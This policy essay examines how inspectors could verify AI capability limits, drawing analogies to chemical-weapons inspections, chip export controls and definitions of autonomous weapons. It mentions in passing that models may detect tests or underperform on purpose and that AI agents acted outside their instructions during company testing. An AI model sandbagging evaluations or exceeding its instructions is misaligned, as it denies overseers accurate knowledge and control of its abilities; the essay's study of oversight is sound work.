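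OpenAI had found the cause in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With the two settings on, Sol completed all six levels.

OpenAI wanted a higher score, so it had a reason to look for those settings. Under a treaty that restricted high-scoring models, a developer would have no reason to tell inspectors about a setting the inspectors had left off. A common harness seems fair for ranking companies against each other, but an inspector needs the best result anyone could get, because people who misuse the model will look for good tools too. Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their ability.

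### The Zero Energy test

The strongest recent confirmation of a dangerous ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. In April 2026, a model completed one of the institute's earlier ranges for the first time, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the range's designers did not know about.

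The institute spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

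GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this network, which puts its success rate there above 78%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a model that failed all 12 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 22%. The result for the two Astra models is therefore much firmer than the result for Sol. Sol's puzzle scores also tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

The successes came on an undefended network, after the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra did break into Zero Energy from where it began, but the runs don't establish that it would have done so from the intended starting point, or that it could break into a particular real company while the company's security staff were watching.

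The error probably matters little overall because both models succeeded so consistently, but in a treaty dispute the accused government would blame the result on it, and the inspectors would have to correct the network and repeat the test. Chemical inspectors can send parts of one sample to two laboratories. AI inspectors could give a second team the same network and model if the developer agreed, though every extra copy of the network makes it more likely that some developer will train on it.

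Zero Energy also lasted much less time than the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected, because models beat it the first time the institute used it. Its pass rate can no longer distinguish a strong hacker from a stronger one, though time and cost still can. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Why the tests are falling behind

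METR has had the same trouble with its time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March good models could do nearly all of METR's software tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and for most of those METR had guessed how long a person would take instead of measuring it. An inspector could not tell whether a tank of precursor exceeded a 10-tonne threshold if the gauge showed only that it held between 5 and 66 tonnes.

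In November METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks with no single right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that a computer can check whether a program works, but not whether a new research direction was a good choice. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its own staff judged none of the designs useful.

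That failure is informative, but it depends on the markers as well as the models. Another panel might have found one or two of the designs useful. A treaty could require several independent panels, at considerable cost, but it would still have to specify how much agreement between them is enough.

Testing models on longer tasks also requires reliable human completion times for comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's method is therefore much better at measuring how fast models improve than at determining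 whether a particular model is above or below a fixed threshold, which an inspector would have to do.

Test results may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all for an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, which may well be true for everyday research. But a person planning an attack might try to find the most a model can do, which employees doing their ordinary jobs are not trying to do.

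### What an inspector would need

Most basically, an inspector needs to know which model is on the machine. A developer that wants a low score could hand over a weaker model and keep the strong one. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a protected part of the chip that can certify which code and weights it has loaded. If the machines serving customers certify the same code and weights, the inspector has tested the model in use. MIRI's *Summary* of their report lists this as a way to detect a substitution.

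Requiring the released model to match the tested one exactly may be too strict. Developers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its weights, and one product may pass a customer's question to any of several models. Inspectors would have to approve a list of versions or decide which changes are too small to matter. The UK institute, for example, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so anyone relying on the result has to assume that OpenAI released something very similar.

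Inspectors also need a version of the model without safeguards. A model trained to refuse to help with a cyberattack may still be able to, and someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing. Normally only the developer can provide a version without safeguards, so an inspector with only a customer account can confirm some abilities but rule out almost none.

Inspectors also need computing power. At $168 an attempt, 299 attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, which any government can afford, but that covers only one kind of attempt with one set of tools. A serious search would also vary the harness, allow much longer reasoning and give the model some extra training in hacking, and each variation would need its own series of attempts. A hostile state with a larger budget could still find a capability that the inspectors had missed.

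The test questions have to stay secret, because a developer that knows them can train the model to fail them. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the company could record every question. If the inspectors take the weights away instead, other governments would have a strong motive to steal them. Scher and Thiergart's protected chips could help with both problems, since they would run only code that both sides had approved and would show neither side the other's secrets. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

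Finally, a model's test results go out of date because developers keep training it and connecting it to new tools. Even without any change to its weights, two settings tripled Sol's puzzle score. By contrast, a chemist's 2018 identification of a nerve agent is still valid. A certificate that a model cannot do something would need an expiry date, which nobody could enforce for a model whose weights anyone can download.

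MIRI's *Summary* says that capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and suggests that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed AI down. That seems plausible, but it means governments would need another limit, probably on computing, before they could rely on a limit on capabilities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers already get some of this access. OpenAI let the UK institute test both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Anthropic has gone further by letting outsiders into its offices. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes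 a team of six with company equipment, desks and access to internal tools.

InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

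Evaluators embedded in a company have advantages that a visiting inspector lacks. Anthropic expects them to watch models develop during training and talk directly to staff (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). A company would find it much harder to swap in a weaker model, or to leave a useful setting switched off, if the evaluators could see how its own researchers use the strong one.

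Even with this access, METR did not firmly establish how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is the subject of one of the company's capability thresholds. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI might be doubling the pace, according to Newsroom America. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

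An evaluator can watch a model succeed or fail at hacking a network, but no single run can demonstrate that AI has doubled the pace of research, because the evaluator has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Inspectors would struggle both to confirm and to rule out abilities like faster research.

Readers outside Anthropic cannot check METR's reasoning, either. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. A rival government would be like a treaty member that received the OPCW's verdict on a sample but not the spectrum behind it.

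The funding of these evaluations is another weakness. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is the hardest of the three to achieve when a team's best evidence is confidential.

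### Testing by legal right

Anthropic entered these arrangements voluntarily and could end them. But since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation, either because a company's documents do not settle whether it is complying or because the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale.

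That is closer to a chemical inspector's position than anything the companies have offered. The Act does not mention a version of the model without safeguards, so the Commission would have to argue that "appropriate technical means" covers one.

A bigger dispute is whether the Commission has authority over unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. But the duty to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold can begin before training is finished, so at least one duty under the Act already applies before release.

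The lawyers seem to be right about a model that a company never releases or uses outside its own research. Their case is weaker once the company uses the model in its business. If they are right, a model may run inside a company for months before the Commission can test it. That would be a serious gap, because some of the incidents of autumn 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, happened during companies' own testing. By contrast, the chemical treaty can require even a research laboratory that sells nothing to declare its Schedule 1 chemicals and accept inspection.

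### Presuming a capability until the developer rules it out

Nobody can prove that a model lacks a capability, so a regime could presume that the model has it until the developer shows otherwise. MIRI's *Summary* describes a related idea, the safety case, in which a developer must make a structured argument that its system is safe. Airlines, oil companies and makers of medical devices already work under such rules.

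This would put the work on the party with the most knowledge and computing power, and an unclear result would lead to precautions rather than no action. Chemical inspectors do something similar on a small scale when they record an "uncertainty" about a plant.

The developer would face the same statistical limit as the inspector, though. After 3,000 failed attempts, the model's success rate could still be 0.1%, and it could be higher with tools the developer hadn't tried. The developer would also have a strong incentive to test badly, because every failure would help clear the model. The rule would have to define exactly what counts as ruling out a capability. It might require 300 failed attempts by testers the developer did not choose, with a fixed budget and some extra training of the model for the task. Governments could agree on such a standard and apply it consistently, as long as they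 remembered that they had agreed on how much doubt to accept.

A developer could make a more convincing case by showing that its model fails easier tasks. A model that cannot break into a small, weakly defended network, even with good tools and extra training, is very unlikely to get into Zero Energy. The gap in difficulty leaves room for imperfect elicitation, though Sol's jump from one level to six shows that the gap has to be very wide. Developers could probably rule out the capability in older and smaller models this way.

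The strongest models do well at the easier tasks, so the presumption that they are dangerous would nearly always stand. In practice, the regime would treat every model near the frontier as dangerous. A compute threshold could identify many of those models at much lower cost, and the developer would know before training whether its model would exceed the threshold.

Whether it is acceptable to presume that a model has a capability depends on what the presumption triggers. If the developer must then guard the model's weights, restrict dangerous requests and let inspectors in, a mistaken presumption wastes some money. If the treaty bans any model with the capability, the same mistake bans a useful model that may be harmless, and few governments would sign such a treaty. In either case, the presumption would apply only to models that inspectors know about.

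## Declaring the end use of chemicals, chips and model weights

Inspectors can approve a plant or test a model and then lose track of it, or its products, when the owner sells to a buyer abroad. Governments try to address this by asking buyers to declare an end use. The declaration is much more useful if someone can later check whether it was true.

### Who may buy a scheduled chemical

The Chemical Weapons Convention has different transfer rules for each schedule. The table draws on the treaty and on a chapter by two OPCW officials in a World Trade Organization publication.

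| | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member | What governments report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the buyer's country may not pass it on | Forbidden | Each shipment, at least 30 days beforehand, by both governments, and again in a yearly declaration |
| Schedule 2 | Allowed | Forbidden since April 2000, except for some weak mixtures and consumer goods | Yearly totals for each chemical and country |
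| Schedule 3 | Allowed | Allowed with an end-use certificate | Yearly totals for each chemical and country |

An end-use certificate is a recipient's written statement of what it will do with an item. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the buyer's government must certify that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and not transferred again. The certificate must also list the types and quantities, the end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users.

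The UK government's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals* requires signatures from the company that will use the chemical and from an official of its government, along with a ministry stamp. If the company will turn the chemical into another product, it must also describe that product and its use. In the United States, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, forbids such exports without a certificate from the importing government, and the exporter may also need a licence.

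Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the treaty. OPCW inspectors have no right to enter these countries, so the treaty requires certificates only where inspectors cannot check them. An exporter who discovers that a certificate was false can refuse the next order but cannot get the chemical back. The treaty's drafters seem to have considered certificates second best, because they allowed certified Schedule 2 exports to non-members for only three years before banning them.

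### When the buyer's and seller's figures disagree

For trade between members, the OPCW compares the exporter's yearly total for each chemical with the importer's. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a gap counts as a discrepancy only if it is larger than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical.

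Even with this allowance, the figures usually don't match. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers above the threshold, and OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70%. The rate was 74% for 2021, according to OPCW (2023), and 71% for 2019.

Many transfer discrepancies have mundane causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing errors, confusion between litres and kilograms, and the figure "1,500", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred tonnes in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in two different years. Some governments count the whole weight of a mixture, while others count only the scheduled chemical in it.

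In one of the OPCW's examples, country A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to country B, which declares only 20. Country A then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap shrinks from 35 tonnes to 15, and the OPCW stops treating it as a discrepancy, though nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

A real diversion could look just like one of these mistakes. The OPCW writes to both governments and encourages them to settle the matter, but if both recheck their records and find no error, they can say so on the form.

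The figures are much better for Schedule 1, where both governments reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. Twenty-nine transfers are easier to track than the 1,613 in the other two schedules, but the rule that both governments must report each transfer beforehand probably also helps. Governments could copy that rule for AI chips.

### Why a chemical's use leaves evidence

A factory consumes a precursor when it uses it, and should end up with a product in a ratio fixed by chemistry. For example, factories react phosgene with bisphenol A to make polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic, and each tonne of phosgene yields at most about 2.6 tonnes of plastic. A company that claims to have used 1,000 tonnes of phosgene this way should have made nearly 2,600 tonnes of polycarbonate. If it made only 1,500 tonnes, more than 400 tonnes of phosgene went somewhere else.

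The company cannot avoid this by claiming that its process needs ten times as much phosgene as everyone else's, because any competent chemist would know that was false. It would also have to store or dispose of the unreacted phosgene.

This fixed ratio strengthens the mass balance that inspectors calculate at Schedule 2 sites, because declarations there must state the types of product as well as the amounts consumed.

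### What a chip buyer has to promise

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials consider licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case. The exporter has to certify that American customers have enough supply, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer has to show that it screens its own customers. American officials can also visit a buyer to check the end use, but they usually need the host government's cooperation. Ansari notes that export controls assume someone can verify how chips are used after a sale, but provide no way to do it.

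In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At about $31,000 for each H100, that sum would buy 80,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run lasting just over a month. The true number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. The charges are only allegations, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

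*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the yearly defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

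The Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to an end-use check. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported chips are, through inspections, statements from the companies that hold them, or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track the chips for American audits.

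The three methods differ greatly in strength. A company's statement is an end-use certificate without the government stamp, while a signal from the chip doesn't depend on the holder's word. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version lets Commerce choose among them and calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, worries that companies could prepare for an audit they see coming. The objection is fair, but it is weaker if the auditors are counting chips that should be there, because a smuggler would have to bring the missing chips back or fill the racks with convincing fakes.

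### Where a chip is and what it does

All these methods mainly show where a chip is. A chip could stay in Singapore, pass every location check and train a model for a company in Beijing.

To catch that, the cloud company that rents out the chip would have to check its customers. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, modelled on those for banks, that would require a cloud company to establish who owns and runs the customer and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's 2023 order on AI sought to introduce identity checks for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

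Cloud companies could check a customer's declared purpose against how the chips behave. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Even if every customer were honest, most of its flags could be false alarms. If the software is right 95% of the time about every kind of job, and 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, it will flag 95 of those and 495 that are not.

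A mass balance can't verify the declared use of a chip, because using a chip doesn't consume it. Suppose a weather service buys 10,000 H100s and certifies that it will use them for forecasting. A year later, an auditor finds all 10,000 chips in place and a year of good forecasts. The service could still have used the chips for something else, since switching a cluster to a different job can take only minutes. At a typical speed, 10,000 chips need just under three days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run.

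An auditor could instead ask for a log of chip-hours and try to balance it against the forecasts produced, but computing has no equivalent of the fixed ratio between phosgene and plastic. One weather forecast may take a hundred times as much computing as another because it uses a finer grid or repeats the calculation with different starting conditions. If the service says its unexplained hours went into more detailed forecasts, the auditor cannot disprove this by looking at the forecasts. Someone would have to monitor the chips while they ran or repeat some of the calculations.

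### A ration of chips for each country

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the rule that came closest to scheduling AI. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips with few restrictions, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could get almost none. Most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

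The national ceiling on chips resembles the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, but it would have restrained much less because chips can be reused. A country with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months and then start another, whereas a tonne of nerve agent cannot be used to make a second tonne.

The rule also put model weights on the export control list if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published, and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. If Sam McCandlish's statement of December 2026 is right, most of that year's Claude models would have been below the 10^26 threshold.

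The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because of the withdrawal, nobody found out whether officials could have enforced a ceiling on chips or tracked exports of model weights.

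### Why nobody can balance a stock of copies

A mass balance works for chemicals partly because a company that ships a tonne has a tonne less in stock. Sending out a copy of model weights doesn't reduce the seller's stock, so comparing stock at the start and end of the year can't reveal how many copies the company sent. The buyer can also make more copies without receiving another shipment.

Copies are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a small portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in under 15 minutes.

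A buyer could still sign a certificate promising to keep the weights on certain machines and not pass them on. The seller could make tiny changes to each buyer's copy so that it could trace a leaked file to that buyer. This might deter an ally from being careless, though a thief could try to obscure those changes with further training. The seller would also need to find a leaked copy it could examine, which may never happen if a foreign government is running it in secret.

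If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control who receives them. People all over the world can download them without stating a purpose, and the developer cannot take them back.

### A lead of about three months

Publishing some models' weights also reduces the value of controlling closed models. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He based these estimates on benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

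The chemical treaty's notices and declarations would be too slow for such a short lead. Requiring 30 days' notice before each transfer, as the treaty does for Schedule 1 chemicals, would use up a third of it. Yearly declarations would be nearly useless. If a company sent the weights of a new frontier model abroad in January 2027, its government would not have to declare the transfer until the end of March 2028. By then, at the current pace, anyone could have been downloading an equally good model for almost a year.

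Guarding weights can still be useful. Three months may be enough time for software companies to fix flaws that a new model can find. The estimate also starts from a model's public release, so a copy stolen while the developer was still using the model privately would give the thief a longer advantage. The lead might grow if chip controls worked better or developers stopped publishing their best models. But a government that wants to control weights should concentrate on preventing theft, because by the time a certificate is filed, the model will probably have lost much of its value as a secret.

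### Does hosting keep the use visible?

Developers can give customers access to a model without transferring its weights. Most customers of the leading closed models send requests to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company's, and receive only the answers. The provider can read the requests, refuse some of them and close an account. A chemical exporter, by contrast, cannot watch a customer's reactor or stop the reaction.

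Record-keeping by the provider is the strongest reply to the problem of copying, and it seems largely sound for ordinary misuse. A provider that keeps records can find out after an attack whether the attacker used its model, and what for. But a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Someone with a forbidden project can also divide it into harmless-looking pieces and send them from different accounts or to different providers.

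Distillation, which trains another model on a model's answers, can also copy its abilities without taking its weights. Collecting 2 trillion tokens of answers through 1,000 accounts over 100 days would take 20 million tokens per account per day, which a provider might mistake for a software company's normal use. American lawmakers from both parties want NIST, the US standards agency, to provide guidance on countering distillation campaigns. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes one sponsor's complaint that these campaigns reward stealing over innovation.

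Hosting also lets only the provider see how a model is used, and under a treaty the provider would often be the party under inspection. Other governments would need access to its records, which contain customers' private conversations and business secrets. If a government runs a model on its own servers for its own military, no outside provider sees the requests.

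## Whether autonomy can be defined as a controlled property

Governments could also try to control systems by how independently they act, regardless of the computing used to train them or their test results. They would first have to define autonomy. In arms-control talks, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software companies call an AI agent autonomous when it works through a long task unsupervised. AI developers' safety plans cover systems that could do AI research, or keep themselves running, without people. These properties need not occur together. A naval mine, for example, attacks ships without further human action but cannot write software.

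### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further operator intervention. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires senior officials' approval for many autonomous weapons, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to some news reports.

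The other definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers and has no inspectors. On 4 September 2026 its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus. The report's key paragraph, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

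According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said at the end of the talks that the description depends on what a system is capable of. The group had considered wording based on a system's design purpose or main function but did not adopt it. The chemical treaty, by contrast, bans chemicals by purpose. Capability seems easier to inspect, since a tester can try out a weapon but can't test what its owner intends to do with it.

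However, the same paragraph excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. The same missile can therefore count as an autonomous weapon in one attack but not in another, depending on how its crew uses it.

It can also be hard to tell which components belong to a weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text only requires them to operate together. EJIL: Talk! describes a network in which one sensor finds the target for the first shot and a different one finds it for the next. Because the combination that counts as the weapon keeps changing, it may be impossible to list its parts in advance. An inspector counting autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to count the drone, the radar or the software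 that connects them.

### What states disagreed about

Much of the argument in the last week was about targets that people choose. Under the reading Norway gave on 1 September (United Nations, 2026), an operator who picks out one enemy vehicle by its licence plate, or a convoy of tanks on a particular road, has determined a specific target or group, but one who tells the weapon to attack enemy vehicles has not. Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every target in the group.

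Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack as well. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August, Ireland agreed that there was a loophole. The Irish delegate argued that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Israel replied the next day that the person who chose the target had already made the critical judgement. China objected that a rule about timing would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition, because armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War and the operators cannot know when these will go off. Singapore added that an operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine the weather or what the enemy does.

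Ireland and Singapore both seem to be right, which makes a rule hard to draft. A judgement about a target goes out of date, but no commander can set the conditions of an attack in advance. A time limit between the decision and the strike would be easier to check than either side's wording, though any figure would be arbitrary.

States also disagreed about whether a weapon had to be lethal to fit the description. Israel, Japan, South Korea and Greece supported adding the words "with lethal force". Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons, and Panama pointed out that the laws of war protect civilians from injury as well as death. Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks, reported in January that the chair had removed a passage defining "lethal". The adopted description mentions loss of life, but under one sub-paragraph a lethal system still counts even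 when a particular use kills nobody.

The treaty's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a binding law, and a clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate". The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped in the final hours. Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March, and under the consensus rule either can block a binding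 text later.

### The same object in two categories

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects a missile, classifies it as a threat and fires, because a sailor might have only seconds to react. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a mode like this. The US directive classes the gun in automatic mode as autonomous but supervised, and exempts such systems from senior review when they protect crewed ships or bases from very fast attacks. The UN wording probably covers the gun even in manual mode, because it can still do everything it does in automatic mode and could hit a crewed aircraft as well as a missile. Navies have relied on the gun since about 1980 and are unlikely to give it up. A treaty would therefore have to regulate when crews may use the automatic mode, but an inspector who examines the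 gun in port can see only which mode it is set to that day.

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a missile for which even the switch would not help, because its classification depends on what the crew knows when they fire it. The US Army designed it to release submunitions, small guided bombs that each search for an armoured vehicle to attack. If the crew fires it at a column of tanks they have identified, the UN wording excludes the missile, although each bomb picks its own tank. If they fire it into a valley where they only expect to find tanks, the missile counts as autonomous.

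The US and UN definitions may also classify the same weapon differently. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to dive into, shows its target to an operator and waits for the operator to press a button, but a software setting can turn this step off. With the step on, the munition seems to be semi-autonomous under the US directive, which classifies a weapon by what it is intended to do, but it is autonomous under the UN wording because it is capable of attacking without the button.

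The answer is less clear if disabling the button means installing new software instead of changing a setting. Any armed drone with a camera and a good enough processor might be one software update away from choosing its own targets. If "capable" includes what a weapon could do after an update, the description covers a large share of modern drones, but if it doesn't, an army can keep the update ready and install it when a war starts.

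Engineers could build a munition that cannot arm itself without a fresh coded signal from its operator. Inspectors could test this physical property on a sample. But a computer at the control station could send the signal automatically, so inspectors would have to examine the station too.

Even when a person must approve an action, they may not be deciding much. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile crew near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide before a human approved the shot based on that classification.

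### A coding agent and its inattentive user

Published scales for software agents mostly describe what the user does. Researchers at the University of Washington proposed a five-level scale in 2025. The user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off. The researchers treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a developer can give a very capable model little freedom or a weak one a lot.

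Suppose a programmer sets a coding agent to ask permission before every command, then clicks "approve" 600 times in half an hour without reading. The settings and the log show close human control, but in practice the programmer is only an observer. The model's weights, the agent's code and its settings would be the same if a colleague read every line before approving it.

The log does record the timing. Six hundred approvals in 1,800 seconds is one every three seconds, which is too fast to read most code. A company could also plant an obviously harmful command now and then, cancel it before it runs, and count how often users approve it. If they approve nine out of ten, their approval is very weak evidence that they checked a command. This would measure attention directly, but it needs the company's cooperation, and users would learn to look out for the planted commands.

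### Could records show that a person decided?

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a similar scheme for weapons. An armed system would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and its owner would give the treaty's staff a cryptographic commitment to the record. If another state questioned an attack, the owner would have to produce a record that matched the commitment. As with AI computing logs, the owner could still have recorded a false approval.

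Inspectors could check such records against the number of people available. If ten operators approved 200 separate attacks in five minutes, they had 3,000 seconds between them, or 15 seconds for each attack. That may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out whether a truck carries soldiers or refugees. This calculation is like a mass balance, with seconds of human attention in place of tonnes, but it is less exact because operators may have studied the targets for hours before the attacks began.

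A second approach is to review the design before the weapon enters service. Reviewers could read the code, look for ways to bypass the approval step and test the weapon with its radio link cut. The expert group's report refers to legal reviews of new weapons, but each state would carry out its own. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Without the code and data, outside reviewers could test only the version they were given. Software can change after the review, so somebody would also have to check in the field that the weapons run the approved version.

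The third kind of evidence comes from the battlefield, where investigators can recover a processor from wreckage and learn what the weapon could have done. If a drone hit a moving vehicle while jamming blocked every radio link, it probably steered itself at the end. But its operator may have chosen that vehicle before losing contact, in which case the UN wording would exclude the drone. The best evidence of that choice would be in the attacker's files.

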